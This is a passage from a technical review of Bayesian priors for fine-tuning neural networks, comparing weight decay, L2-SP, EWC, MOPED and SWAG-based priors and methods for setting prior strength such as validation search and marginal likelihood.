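| (0.5, −4, 0) | 10.25 | 0 |
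| (3, 2, 0) | 16 | 4 |
| (3, −2, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Balanced layers produce this pattern because a coefficient near zero has two tiny weights, each of which scales the other's gradient, so the coefficient grows very slowly at first. A coefficient must pass through this slow region to change sign, but one that is already large can change size easily. The starting point therefore affects which inputs matter and in which direction, but has very little effect on how much they matter.

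That is enough to save a lot of data. Without noise, and with independent Gaussian inputs, Declèves and colleagues prove that fine-tuning recovers the right coefficients once the number of examples exceeds a constant times

s + f + m log d

plus a small term for the desired confidence. Here d is the number of inputs, s the number that matter, f the number that pretraining wrongly selected, and m the number of relevant inputs that it missed or gave the wrong sign. Suppose that 100 of a million inputs matter. If pretraining found 95 of them with the right signs and selected no others, the expression is about 170. With no pretraining it is about 1,480.

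With noisy labels, an exact fit is no longer desirable, so training has to stop early. For balanced layers, the theory then guarantees that, with enough data and sufficiently strong signals, training finds the missing inputs before it adds new irrelevant ones. It does not guarantee that training removes irrelevant inputs inherited from pretraining, because coefficients that keep their pretrained signs are not penalized. An explicit penalty that is reduced but still positive for inherited coefficients can remove these inputs. However, the explicit penalty in this comparison ignores signs, so it cannot benefit when the pretrained signs are correct.

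*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) extends the argument to a network that must learn one new feature while keeping those from pretraining. The number of examples needed grows with the number of inputs to the network but not with the number of old features. That many examples would be too few if training started from random weights. The proof requires the output weights to learn far faster than the hidden ones, and updating both at the same rate can damage the pretrained features. An implicit prior therefore depends on the learning rates as well as the initial weights, which makes it harder to state or adjust than an explicit one.

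### Targets that the pretrained features do not fit

The image collections in the 2018 experiments closely resemble the datasets used for pretraining. *Rethinking the Hyperparameters for Fine-tuning* (Li, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2020) points out that the dog collection was built from ImageNet images, and that Caltech 256 shares at least 200 categories with ImageNet. The same dog photographs may therefore have contributed to both the prior and the likelihood.

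They repeated the comparison, this time searching the settings for both penalties equally thoroughly. They also added four collections that they considered less similar to ImageNet. The figures are classification errors, so lower is better.

| Target task | Weight decay | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 16.8% | 13.9% |
| Caltech 256 | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Indoor scenes | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| Birds | 22.5% | 22.3% |
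| Cars | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| Flowers | 5.7% | 5.3% |
| Aircraft | 13.0% | 13.3% |

Li, Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that weight decay is very competitive on the last four tasks. L2-SP still had lower error on three of them, but the differences are at most about half a point. Of the first three tasks, only dog classification has a gap close to the 2018 one. The indoor-scene results are not directly comparable because the 2020 experiment used weights pretrained on ImageNet instead of Places 365.

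One suggestion is that L2-SP may help by changing the effective learning rate, not by supplying knowledge. Many image networks use batch normalisation, which rescales the output of each unit to a standard size. Multiplying the weights that enter a unit by a constant then leaves the function unchanged, but a gradient step has a larger effect on small weights than on large ones. The effective learning rate is roughly η/‖w‖², where η is the chosen learning rate, so halving the weights quadruples it. Weight decay shrinks the weights and so raises the effective learning rate, whereas L2-SP keeps their overall size stable. Slower learning is better when the target task resembles the source task, and lowering η would also slow learning.

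The learning rate matters. In separate experiments on the dogs, Li, Chaudhari and colleagues reduced the effective rate twentyfold by removing momentum and halving η. The error under ordinary weight decay fell from 17.2% to 10.2%, a larger improvement than any L2-SP achieved in the tables above. With no decay, the error was 10.1%. They also found that the L2-SP term grew considerably during training on the dogs before it levelled off, so staying close to w₀ may not be what makes the method work. But the learning rate does not fully explain L2-SP's advantage, because their search covered the learning rate for both penalties and L2-SP still beat weight decay on the dogs by 2.9 points.

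Batch normalisation also makes L2-SP harder to justify as a statement of belief. Doubling all the weights that enter a normalised unit doesn't change the network's predictions, but it moves those weights far from their pretrained values, so the prior assigns them a lower density.

Plested, Shen and Gedeon (2021), in *Rethinking binary hyperparameters for deep transfer learning for image classification*, found targets on which L2-SP did worse. They fine-tuned a network pretrained on ImageNet on four datasets, each with fewer than 10,000 training images. To measure how well the pretrained features fit each target, they trained only a new head on the frozen features and compared its accuracy with that of the whole network trained from scratch.

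| Target task | Frozen features | From scratch | Weight decay | L2-SP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech 256 | 83.4% | 67.2% | 83.7% | 84.5% |
| Textures | 74.6% | 66.8% | 77.3% | 78.3% |
| Cars | 64.2% | 92.7% | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| Aircraft | 59.9% | 88.8% | 93.8% | 93.3% |

L2-SP improved results on the targets where frozen features beat training from scratch and worsened them on the others. Plested and colleagues write that it did worse on all three targets that differ from ImageNet, but their figures show a gain on textures. A standard measure of similarity between image collections would have predicted these results poorly, since it rated aircraft as closer to ImageNet than textures were. Four targets are too few to establish a rule, and the losses are small. Still, the pattern fits the one-weight example, in which a narrow prior helped or harmed depending on whether its centre suited the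 target.

For cars and aircraft, the best L2-SP strength was 0.0001, a hundredth of the best value for Caltech 256. Tuning the strength limits the damage from a bad centre because a weak enough penalty barely constrains the backbone. Plested and colleagues also tried L2-SP on the lower layers, which usually learn more general features, and weight decay on the upper ones. This raised accuracy to 93.9% on aircraft and 94.6% on cars, about the same as with weight decay on all layers.

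### Variational priors from trained weights

Each of these experiments produces a single network. *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes* (Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo, 2019) introduces MOPED, a method that uses trained weights in variational inference, where each weight has its own Gaussian approximate posterior. MOPED first trains an ordinary network without a prior, then uses its weights as both the means of the prior and the initial means of the approximate posterior. The initial posterior standard deviation of each weight is a fixed fraction of the trained weight's absolute value.

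The gains were largest on networks that the standard method failed to train at all. The last two columns give the accuracy of variational inference without and with MOPED.

| Task | Ordinary network | Standard variational inference | MOPED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in video | 85.1% | 2.9% | 86.7% |
| City sounds | 81.7% | 14.3% | 81.9% |
| Eye disease | 84.2% | 84.3% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 56 layers | 92.6% | 89.6% | 92.7% |

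MOPED changes both the prior and the starting point, so these results don't show the effect of either one alone. The paper is also inconsistent about the prior's variance, which is 1 for every weight in the description of the method but comes from the trained network, along with the mean, in a later passage.

If the prior's variance is 1, centring it on the pretrained weights can hardly matter. For a trained weight of 0.05 and an initial posterior standard deviation of 0.005, the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior is about 4.8, and moving the prior's mean from zero to 0.05 reduces it by only 0.001. Most of the improvement would then come from starting the posterior at good weights with little noise.

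Later users have made the prior much narrower. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation*, a 2025 study of forecasting where storms will form, sets the prior standard deviation to a tenth of each trained weight's absolute value. A weight of 0.5 gets a standard deviation of 0.05, and a weight of 0.01 gets 0.001. Moving the larger weight by 0.1 adds 2 to the MAP penalty, while moving the smaller one by the same amount adds 5,000. This rule treats small weights as almost certain, although a weight may be small only because it wasn't needed to fit the first dataset.

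Krishnan and colleagues' method also differs from L2-SP in that it centres the prior on the weights of a network trained on the target task itself, so the same labels enter both the prior and the likelihood. This does little harm when the prior variance is 1, but it can make the posterior far too confident when the prior standard deviation is a tenth of each weight's magnitude.

### Weight decay in recent practice

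Tompa, Varga-Umbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLIP foundation models*, advise setting weight decay to zero when fine-tuning networks that predict the forces between atoms. Like Li, Grandvalet and Davoine, they argue that decay drives the weights away from the pretrained solution. In ordinary fine-tuning, they limit this drift with a lower learning rate and heavier averaging of the weights over successive steps, rather than a penalty that pulls the weights towards that solution. In Bayesian terms, the prior is flat, and the pretrained weights affect the result only as the starting point for training.

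*Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026) describes Selective Projection Decay, which Tian and colleagues proposed in 2024. At each step, the method checks the gradient for every block of weights and pulls a block towards its pretrained values only if the update seems likely to increase the loss. Like L2-SP, it centres the penalty on the pretrained weights, but the penalty doesn't correspond to any fixed prior because it switches on and off during training.

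Weight decay remains useful in pretraining, where no better centre than zero is available. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that language models pretrained with stronger decay gained more from fine-tuning. Some performed worse than other models after pretraining but better after fine-tuning, so the pretrained network with the lowest loss does not always provide the best starting weights.

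## Adding the shape of the pretrained solution

L2-SP puts the same penalty on every move of a given length away from the pretrained weights, even though some moves hardly change the loss on the source task and others raise it sharply. A prior can encode this difference in its covariance matrix S.

Let d = w − w₀ be the displacement from the pretrained weights. With the prior N(w₀, S), the MAP penalty is ½ dᵀS⁻¹d. Suppose the source data constrain one direction loosely, with variance 4, and another tightly, with variance 0.01. The penalty for a step of length 1 is then 1/(2 × 4) = 0.125 in the loose direction and 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 in the tight one. L2-SP uses the same variance in every direction, so it penalizes both steps equally. If that variance is 4, a few noisy target examples can move the weights away from values that the source data had determined precisely. If it is 0.01, the penalty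 prevents harmless changes in the loose direction.

Free and stiff directions rarely line up with individual weights. In a model that predicts w₁ + w₂, the source data may fix the sum precisely but contain no information about the difference. With variance 0.01 along the sum and 4 along the difference, each weight has a variance of 2.005, and the correlation between them is −0.995. The constraint on the sum appears only in the correlation. Dropping the correlation and keeping the two variances reduces the penalty for a unit step along the sum from 50 to 0.25. Keeping only the diagonal of S⁻¹ instead gives a penalty of about 25 for a unit step in either direction, which is 200 times too large along the difference. In this example, both shortcuts turn the prior back into L2-SP.

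Large networks nevertheless need some shortcut of this kind. The 50-layer residual network in many of these experiments has over 23 million backbone weights, so its full covariance matrix has about 5 × 10¹⁴ entries, far too many to store. Storing a mean, a diagonal and five directions takes only seven vectors of 23 million numbers each, about 640 megabytes.

### Curvature at the pretrained weights

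The Laplace approximation reads the covariance off the curvature of the loss. Let L(w) be the source loss, summed over the examples, plus the penalty from the source task's own prior. At its minimum w₀ the slope is zero, so nearby

L(w) ≈ L(w₀) + ½ dᵀHd

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives. The posterior is proportional to e^(−L), so it is approximately a Gaussian with mean w₀ and covariance H⁻¹. High curvature means low variance. According to Arbel and colleagues, MacKay made the first extensive study of the method for neural networks in 1992. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, point out that it needs no change to training, so one can apply it even to a network downloaded from the internet.

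The Hessian of a real network can have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Most implementations therefore replace the part that comes from the data with the Fisher information matrix:

F = Σₙ E[g gᵀ], where g = ∇ log p(y | xₙ, w₀)

The sum is over the source inputs, and the expectation is over labels y drawn from the network's own predictions. Computing F requires only first derivatives, and F never implies negative curvature. For a two-class classifier with a single weight w and output wx, each example contributes p(1 − p)x², where p is the predicted probability of one class. With x = 1, an example contributes 0.25 if p = 0.5 and 0.0099 if p = 0.99.

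Some definitions, including the one in *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026), use the observed labels instead of labels drawn from the network's predictions. Daxberger and colleagues call this version the empirical Fisher and warn that it is a different matrix. If the network is 99% sure and correct, the example contributes only (1 − 0.99)² = 0.0001, about a hundredth of what it contributes on average when labels are drawn from the predictions. A network that fits its training labels almost perfectly can therefore appear far less constrained than it is.

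F is as large as H, so it needs simplifying too. The crudest option keeps only the diagonal. Kronecker-factored methods treat each layer separately and approximate its part of F by combining one matrix for the layer's inputs with another for its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces 10¹² entries with two million. A third option applies the Laplace approximation to the last layer alone, which is the default in Daxberger and colleagues' software. That works well for uncertainty on the original task, but it doesn't help build a prior for the backbone, because transfer learning discards the last layer.

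### Elastic weight consolidation

The best-known prior with a Fisher diagonal was designed to stop networks forgetting. A network that learns task A and then task B usually loses its ability at A, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, use the posterior from task A as the prior for task B. They approximate it with a Gaussian centred on the weights learned for A, whose inverse variances are the diagonal entries of F. The penalty is

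(α/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²

"Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks" compares the penalty to a set of springs, stiffest for the weights that matter most to task A, and calls the method elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Setting every Fᵢ to 1 gives the L2-SP penalty.

Their first test was a series of digit-recognition tasks, each of which shuffled the pixels of every image in its own fixed way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the new task well. With EWC, the network learned new tasks and remembered the earlier ones. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn, with scores scaled so that human-level play of all ten would total 10. Without the penalty, the total stayed below 1 because the network never played more than one game well. With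 EWC, it learned several games, though it did not match ten separate networks.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested whether the Fisher diagonal measures importance correctly by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on a single game. Noise scaled by the inverse Fisher values, which falls mostly on weights with low values, did less damage than noise spread evenly, so the diagonal is informative. However, noise confined to weights that are irrelevant according to the Fisher matrix did as much damage as the inverse-Fisher noise, when it should have done none. One possible cause is that the matrix describes the network at a single setting of its weights. If a ReLU unit is off for every source input, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, but a larger change can switch it on.

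The brain-scan paper and *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) still present EWC with a diagonal matrix. For networks that generate images by gradually removing noise, *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) replaces the diagonal with a single direction in weight space.

The evidence for Fisher weighting is much weaker in transfer learning. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine tested the EWC penalty, which they called L2-SP-Fisher, in the same experiments as L2-SP. They estimated F on the source images. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on the source task after fine-tuning.

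| Target task | Target accuracy, L2-SP | Target accuracy, L2-SP-Fisher | Source loss, L2-SP | Source loss, L2-SP-Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 84.2% | 84.0% | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| Dog breeds | 85.1% | 85.1% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Caltech 256, 30 images per class | 83.5% | 83.3% | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Caltech 256, 60 images per class | 86.4% | 86.0% | 3.6 | 3.2 |

Fisher weighting always preserved slightly more performance on the source task but never improved performance on the target task. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine had expected it to help. They suggest that importance to the source task may be less relevant when only target accuracy counts. A weight that is crucial for telling ImageNet's classes apart may be the one that has to change to classify skin lesions. A weight with a Fisher value near zero has almost no penalty, so a small target dataset can move it far on weak evidence.

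### A Gaussian fitted to a training run

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, estimates the shape without computing any curvature. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, take a trained network and continue training it on the same data at a high, constant learning rate. Each step uses a random batch of examples, so the weights never settle. The idea is that they drift further in flat directions than in steep ones, where the loss soon pushes them back. The method records the weights at regular intervals, once per pass through the data for small datasets and four times per pass for ImageNet, and fits a Gaussian to the records w₁, …, w_T:

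mean: w̄ = (1/T) Σ wₜ

diagonal part: Σ_diag = (1/T) Σ wₜ² − w̄²

low-rank part: Σ_low = DDᵀ / (K − 1)

covariance: S = ½ (Σ_diag + Σ_low)

The squares apply to each weight separately. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues print the diagonal part without a square, which would let positive and negative deviations cancel. The K columns of D hold the deviations of the last K records from the running mean. The factor of ½ is there because both parts include each weight's variance.

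Suppose that a run with two weights produces the records (3, 1), (3.5, 0.5) and (2.5, 1.5). The mean is (3, 1), and each weight has a diagonal entry of 0.17. If we take all three deviations from the final mean, for simplicity, the low-rank part gives each weight a variance of 0.25 and the pair a covariance of −0.25. Averaging the two parts gives S, which has variances of 0.21 and a covariance of −0.125. The sum of the weights stayed constant during the run, so their correlation was −1. In S it is only −0.6, because the diagonal part contains no covariances and averaging therefore halves the covariance from the low-rank part. As a result, the fitted Gaussian has a variance of 0.08 in the direction of the sum, compared with 0.33 in the direction of the difference.

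Maddox and colleagues tested the method on a 164-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. They moved the weights along the main directions of the SWAG covariance and measured the loss. The low-loss region was wider in the directions where SWAG gave a larger variance. On the same task, averaging over samples from one SWAG Gaussian gave an NLL of 0.66, compared with 0.69 for an ensemble of three separately trained networks.

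They also give reasons for caution. The theory linking training fluctuations to the posterior relies on assumptions that they found do not hold in deep networks. A training run explores only a few of the millions of directions, so they expect SWAG to underestimate the variance in most of the others. The size of the fluctuations also depends on the learning rate, so the overall scale of S partly depends on the training setup. They also cite an argument by Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer that training moves mainly in the directions where the loss curves most steeply. If so, a large variance could mark a direction in which predictions change quickly, whereas a prior should assign large variance to directions in which they change slowly.

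### From source posterior to target prior

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues turned SWAG into a way of making priors for transfer learning. *Pre-Train Your Loss* uses two kinds of ImageNet network. Some learned from labels, and one learned by SimCLR, a self-supervised method that needs no labels and trains the network to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image. The procedure has four steps:

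1. Continue training the pretrained network on the source loss and fit a SWAG Gaussian to its weights.
2. Discard the old head, keeping only the backbone's part of the mean and covariance.
3. Multiply the covariance by a factor λ of at least 1, chosen on held-out target data.
4. Give the new head a zero-centred Gaussian prior, then either find the MAP estimate for the target task or sample from the posterior.

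The penalty is easy to compute in spite of the 23 million weights. Write the widened covariance as A + QQᵀ, where A is diagonal and Q has one column for each direction kept. A standard matrix identity then gives

penalty = ½ dᵀA⁻¹d − ½ uᵀ(I + QᵀA⁻¹Q)⁻¹u, with u = QᵀA⁻¹d

The first term is a diagonal penalty like EWC's, with a separate strength for each weight. The second term reduces the penalty for moving along the directions in Q, and with five directions it requires inverting only a 5 × 5 matrix. In the example with variances 4 and 0.01, suppose A is 0.01 in both directions and Q supplies the other 3.99 in the high-variance direction. The first term then gives a penalty of 50 for a unit step in either direction. In the high-variance direction, the second term subtracts 49.875, which leaves 0.125.

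The low-rank part of this prior can only widen it. It cannot represent the data fixing a combination of many weights, such as their sum, while each weight varies widely by itself. In all but five directions, the diagonal determines how tightly the prior constrains the weights. A rank-1 Fisher matrix on its own instead constrains one direction and leaves the rest free.

A prior has to be built only once, since anyone can reuse it after it is published. In the preprint, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues estimate that building it takes about as much compute as 30 epochs of pretraining (an epoch is one pass through the source data). The conference version instead gives a quarter of an ImageNet epoch as an example, and adds that tuning λ lengthens fine-tuning by about a seventh. MAP estimation with the prior then takes essentially as long as standard fine-tuning. Sampling takes more compute. Shwartz-Ziv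 and colleagues ran five sampling chains, which took about five times as long as standard training, and averaged ten networks for each prediction.

### Testing the covariance

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues first tested whether the weights can move along the directions that the prior loosens without hurting performance on the target task. They trained a new CIFAR-10 head on the frozen SimCLR backbone, then moved the backbone's weights along the five leading directions of the covariance. The test loss rose much less than it did along ten random directions, which eases the worry that SWAG picks out steep directions, at least for this target. But moving the weights along a flat direction barely changes the loss, so this result doesn't show that the covariance can improve a MAP estimate. For that, the loosened directions must also lead to better weights for the target task.

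Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues ran a more direct test, keeping the pretrained mean but replacing the learned covariance with equal variance in every direction, tuned on validation data. On CIFAR-100, the learned covariance gave lower error at all training-set sizes, from 10 images to 50,000. They then varied the number of directions in the learned covariance from zero, which leaves only the diagonal, to nine. Error fell, then levelled off, later for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. The improvement was roughly half a percentage point on either dataset, though they describe it as dramatic. The error rates in this test, around 4% for CIFAR-10 and 17% for CIFAR-100, match those they report elsewhere for all 50,000 training images, so the test shows little about how many directions a small dataset needs.

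They also compared the two kinds of source. The table gives test errors for the 50-layer network with 1,000 target images. The columns for the prior use an average over posterior samples, and the other columns use single networks from standard fine-tuning.

| Target task | Prior from labels | Prior from SimCLR | Fine-tuning from labels | Fine-tuning from SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.9% | 21.6% | 36.5% | 36.8% |
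| CIFAR-100 | 38.8% | 37.3% | 42.7% | 45.5% |
| Flowers | 8.5% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 8.7% |
| Pets | 24.6% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 25.0% |

The SimCLR prior did better on all four tasks and at the other dataset sizes. On the two CIFAR tasks, the SimCLR weights were no better than the supervised ones as a starting point but still made a better prior. Harvey and colleagues later got much lower errors on CIFAR-10 from standard fine-tuning, so the last two columns are useful for comparing the sources but don't show how well fine-tuning can do.

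The source of the prior also mattered in image segmentation, where the network labels every pixel. With MAP estimation on two datasets, the supervised prior improved the overlap between predicted and true regions by at most 0.1 points over weight decay, while the SimCLR prior improved it by 0.3 and 0.6 points. Some of the SimCLR gain may come from different starting weights, because the weight-decay network started from the supervised ones.

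Harvey and colleagues repeated the comparison between learned and equal variances on other tasks, using the SimCLR mean and covariance that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues had released. They computed only MAP estimates. Each figure is the average accuracy over three training sets.

| Target task | Training images | Equal variance | Diagonal plus five directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 56.7% | 58.7% |
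| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 81.9% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Pets | 370 | 55.5% | 57.4% |
| Flowers | 510 | 79.1% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft | 1,000 | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Aircraft | 5,000 | 85.9% | 84.2% |

In three of these rows, the two priors' results across the three training sets do not overlap. The learned covariance is ahead on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images, and equal variance is ahead on CIFAR-10 with 50,000 and on aircraft with 5,000. On photographs of skin lesions, the AUROC with 1,000 images was 0.865 with equal variance and 0.866 with the learned covariance. The learned covariance had a tuning advantage, because Harvey and colleagues searched over λ separately for it but used a single setting for both backbone and head in the equal-variance prior. They conclude that the gains are too inconsistent to make the learned low-rank covariance the default, though it may add a couple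 of points on some small datasets.

The two groups tested slightly different priors. Harvey and colleagues found that the released code multiplied the diagonal part by λ but the low-rank part by λ². At λ = 1,000, this makes the variance along the five directions a thousand times larger, relative to the diagonal, than the paper's formula implies. The code also applied ordinary weight decay to the backbone, which pulled its weights towards zero while the prior pulled them towards their pretrained values. Harvey and colleagues corrected both problems but kept a third feature that the paper does not mention, an extra 0.1 added to the variance of every weight. When λ is small, this constant can far exceed the learned variances, making the prior much like L2-SP.

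The difference between sampling and MAP estimation may matter more. In directions that the target data do not constrain, as with the dead pixels in MNIST, the MAP estimate stays at the prior's centre, but posterior samples spread as widely as the prior. In the opening example, the prior's standard deviation is 2 in the free direction and 0.1 in the stiff one. If it were 2 in every direction, many of the sampled networks would have ruined features. The shape of the covariance therefore affects a Bayesian average even in directions where it cannot affect a MAP estimate. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues averaged over samples when they compared the two covariances on CIFAR-100, so their result is compatible with the mixed MAP results of Harvey and colleagues.

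## Setting how strongly the prior should pull

The source task gives a pretrained prior its centre and shape, but the right width depends on how far the best weights for the target task lie from the pretrained ones. The source data contain no information about that distance, so the width has to be set another way.

### Why the source posterior is too narrow

A posterior narrows as data accumulate. In the one-weight example, the misleading source gave the prior N(−1, 0.25). With a hundred times as much source data, the prior's variance would fall to about 0.0025. It would then count 400 times as much as the target data, and the estimate would be −0.99, although the target data alone give 2.0. The extra data would determine more precisely which weight suits the source task, but they wouldn't make that weight suit the target any better. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues therefore multiply the source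 covariance by a prior scale factor, λ.

Setting λ = 1 is plain sequential updating, which is correct if both datasets come from the same distribution. As λ grows, the penalty on the backbone weakens, until the pretrained weights matter only as the starting point for training. The table shows the effect of several values of λ on the two source posteriors, again assuming that the right value is 1.8.

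| λ | Prior variance | Estimate, helpful source | Average squared error | Estimate, misleading source | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.68 | 0.07 | −0.40 | 5.06 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.80 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 2.21 |
| 16 | 4 | 1.92 | 0.64 | 1.40 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 25 | 1.98 | 0.92 | 1.88 | 0.94 |
| No prior | – | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

With λ = 16, the misleading source does slightly less harm than having no prior, but the helpful source loses most of its value. If b is the distance from the prior's mean to the right value and s² is the prior variance after scaling, the average squared error is

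(b² + s⁴) / (1 + s²)²

This is smallest when s² = b². The best λ is therefore about 31 for the misleading source and 0.16 for the helpful one. In practice nobody knows b, so λ has to be estimated from the target data.

Values of λ from different priors are not comparable. Widening the sharpened posterior N(−1, 0.0025) to a variance of 4 takes λ = 1,600 instead of 16, even though the two tasks are just as similar. In L2-SP, S is the identity, so λ is the prior variance and λ = 1 has no special meaning.

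Multiplying the source variances by a single number also assumes that the target weights differ most from the source weights in the directions where the source data were least informative. Suppose the source variances in two directions are 4 and 0.01. With λ = 100 they become 400 and 1, so the first is still 400 times the second. If the target weights instead differ from the source weights by a random amount with variance 1 in every direction, the prior should add 1 to both variances. This gives 5 and 1.01, which is much closer to L2-SP.

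### The cost of a wrong λ

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 over a range of λ, using the 50-layer network and the prior from SimCLR. Accuracy rose as they widened the prior, reached a peak, then declined. Values that were too small hurt performance much more than values that were too large. (The scaling error in the released code may affect where the peak lies.)

The one-weight example has the same asymmetry. Too large a λ can raise the error to at most 1.00, the error of the data alone, whereas the error from too small a λ grows with the square of the distance between the source and target values. For a network, the worst case with too wide a prior is milder still, because training starts from the pretrained weights. This benefit applies to MAP estimation but not to a Bayesian average, whose samples spread out as the prior widens.

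### Searching with validation data

Minimising the penalised training loss over λ as well as the weights does not work, because making λ infinite always reduces the penalty to zero. The usual solution is to hold out some labelled target examples, train once with each candidate value, and keep the value whose trained model predicts the held-out labels best.

Searching for a good λ takes many training runs, because the head's variance τ and the learning rate need tuning too. In *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2026) tried 36 combinations of λ and τ for L2-SP, each at four learning rates. Each run on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images took 37 minutes, and the whole search took 88.5 hours on one A100 GPU. The search for the learned covariance covered 60 combinations and took 148.7 hours.

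A search also needs a range of candidate values, and researchers have chosen ranges that do not overlap. Harvey and colleagues point out that Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues recommended values of λ from 1 to 10¹⁰, while Rudner and colleagues later searched from 0.00001 to 0.001 for the same prior and datasets.

Small validation sets add noise to the choice of prior strength. Holding out a fifth of 370 pet photographs leaves 74 for validation, and an accuracy near 88% on that set has a standard error of almost four percentage points. Harvey and colleagues compared likelihoods instead of accuracies, which uses more of the information in each image but does not remove the noise.

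Any claim about saving time depends on the size of the grid, which is partly a choice. For an earlier version of the work, *Learning the Regularization Strength for Deep Fine-Tuning via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective*, Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) searched only six regularisation settings for L2-SP, which took about 16 hours. The larger 2026 grid gave CIFAR-10 accuracies 0.1 to 1.4 points higher.

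### Marginal likelihood

We can choose λ without validation data by maximizing the evidence, or marginal likelihood, which is the denominator in Bayes' rule. The evidence averages the likelihood over the prior, so it depends on λ and is written p(D | λ) here. It is low when the prior is very narrow and in the wrong place, and also when the prior is very wide, because a wide prior spreads its probability over many datasets that did not occur. In the one-weight example, the evidence is the density of N(m, s² + 1) at the observed value of 2.0. For the misleading source, it peaks at s² = 8, or λ = 32, which is close to the best value, and is about eight times as high there as at λ = 1.

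For the helpful source, the evidence is highest at λ = 0, which fixes the weight at 1.6 with no uncertainty. One observation is too little to set a width. In a network, millions of weights share one λ, so its estimate can be much more stable.

Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, approximate the evidence with the Laplace method:

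log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) + log p(ŵ | λ) − ½ log det(H/2π)

Here ŵ is the current estimate of the weights, and H is the curvature of the training loss plus the penalty. The method alternates between ordinary training and gradient steps on the prior variances that increase this quantity. Each layer can have its own variance, and Immer and colleagues tuned around 400 such settings in one residual network, far too many for a grid search. Training took about twice as long as one ordinary run. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, a convolutional network reached 80.5% accuracy, compared with 77.4% when cross-validation set the prior.

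*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that the evidence is the wrong measure of how well a trained model will predict new data. By the chain rule, the log evidence is a sum of scores for predicting the first example from the prior alone, the second after seeing the first, and so on. The early predictions count as much as the late ones, but only the late ones resemble predicting new data after training. A wide prior makes the first few predictions poor, which lowers the evidence even if the model then learns quickly. In the one-weight example, raising the prior variance from 400 to 40,000 changes the estimate by less than 0.01 but cuts the evidence by a factor of ten.

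Their experiment with sums of sine and cosine waves shows the consequence. They generated data from nine frequencies, then compared a model with all nine to one with only three, using an N(0, 1) prior for every coefficient. The larger model predicted better after about 50 observations, but its evidence stayed lower until there were 297. When they narrowed the priors for the higher frequencies to match the true coefficients, the larger model did well with both few and many observations.

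Lotfi and colleagues propose dropping the early terms from the sum, which gives the conditional marginal likelihood. In their experiments, it tracked test accuracy more reliably than the full sum did. For neural networks, it still requires a separate training run for each candidate, and when Harvey and colleagues tested it, its results were similar to those of grid search.

The Laplace method adds its own error because it describes only one peak of the posterior. If widening a prior covers more equally good peaks, the marginal likelihood can stay constant while the Laplace estimate of it falls. Lotfi and colleagues warn that this makes the method unreliable for setting the width of a prior. The objection is weaker for a narrow prior centred on pretrained weights, because such a prior gives almost no probability to distant peaks. Arbel and colleagues review these criticisms and still consider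 the marginal likelihood a reasonable basis for choosing between models.

Immer and colleagues tested priors centred at zero. When Harvey and colleagues applied the method to a pretrained 50-layer network, it matched grid search with a zero-centred prior but failed with L2-SP. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy with L2-SP was 35.0%, compared with 69.0% for grid search. Its NLL was 2.30, the same as that of a classifier that gives all ten classes equal probability. This is probably because the backbone's displacement and the head's weights both start near zero under L2-SP. A very narrow prior then has a high density at the current weights, and once the prior has narrowed, it stops them from moving. A prior centred at zero cannot shrink in this way around pretrained weights that are far from zero. The failure was less severe in ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, and did not occur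 in BERT, a language model.

### Why the evidence lower bound underfits

Variational inference offers another estimate. For any approximate posterior q, the quantity

E_q[log p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p)

is at most the log evidence, and so its name is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The first term rewards fitting the labels, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. One can maximise it over q and λ together in a single training run.

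Harvey and colleagues use a Gaussian q with one variance σ² for every weight, since a full covariance matrix would be far too large. With this q and the L2-SP prior, the best λ at any point in training is

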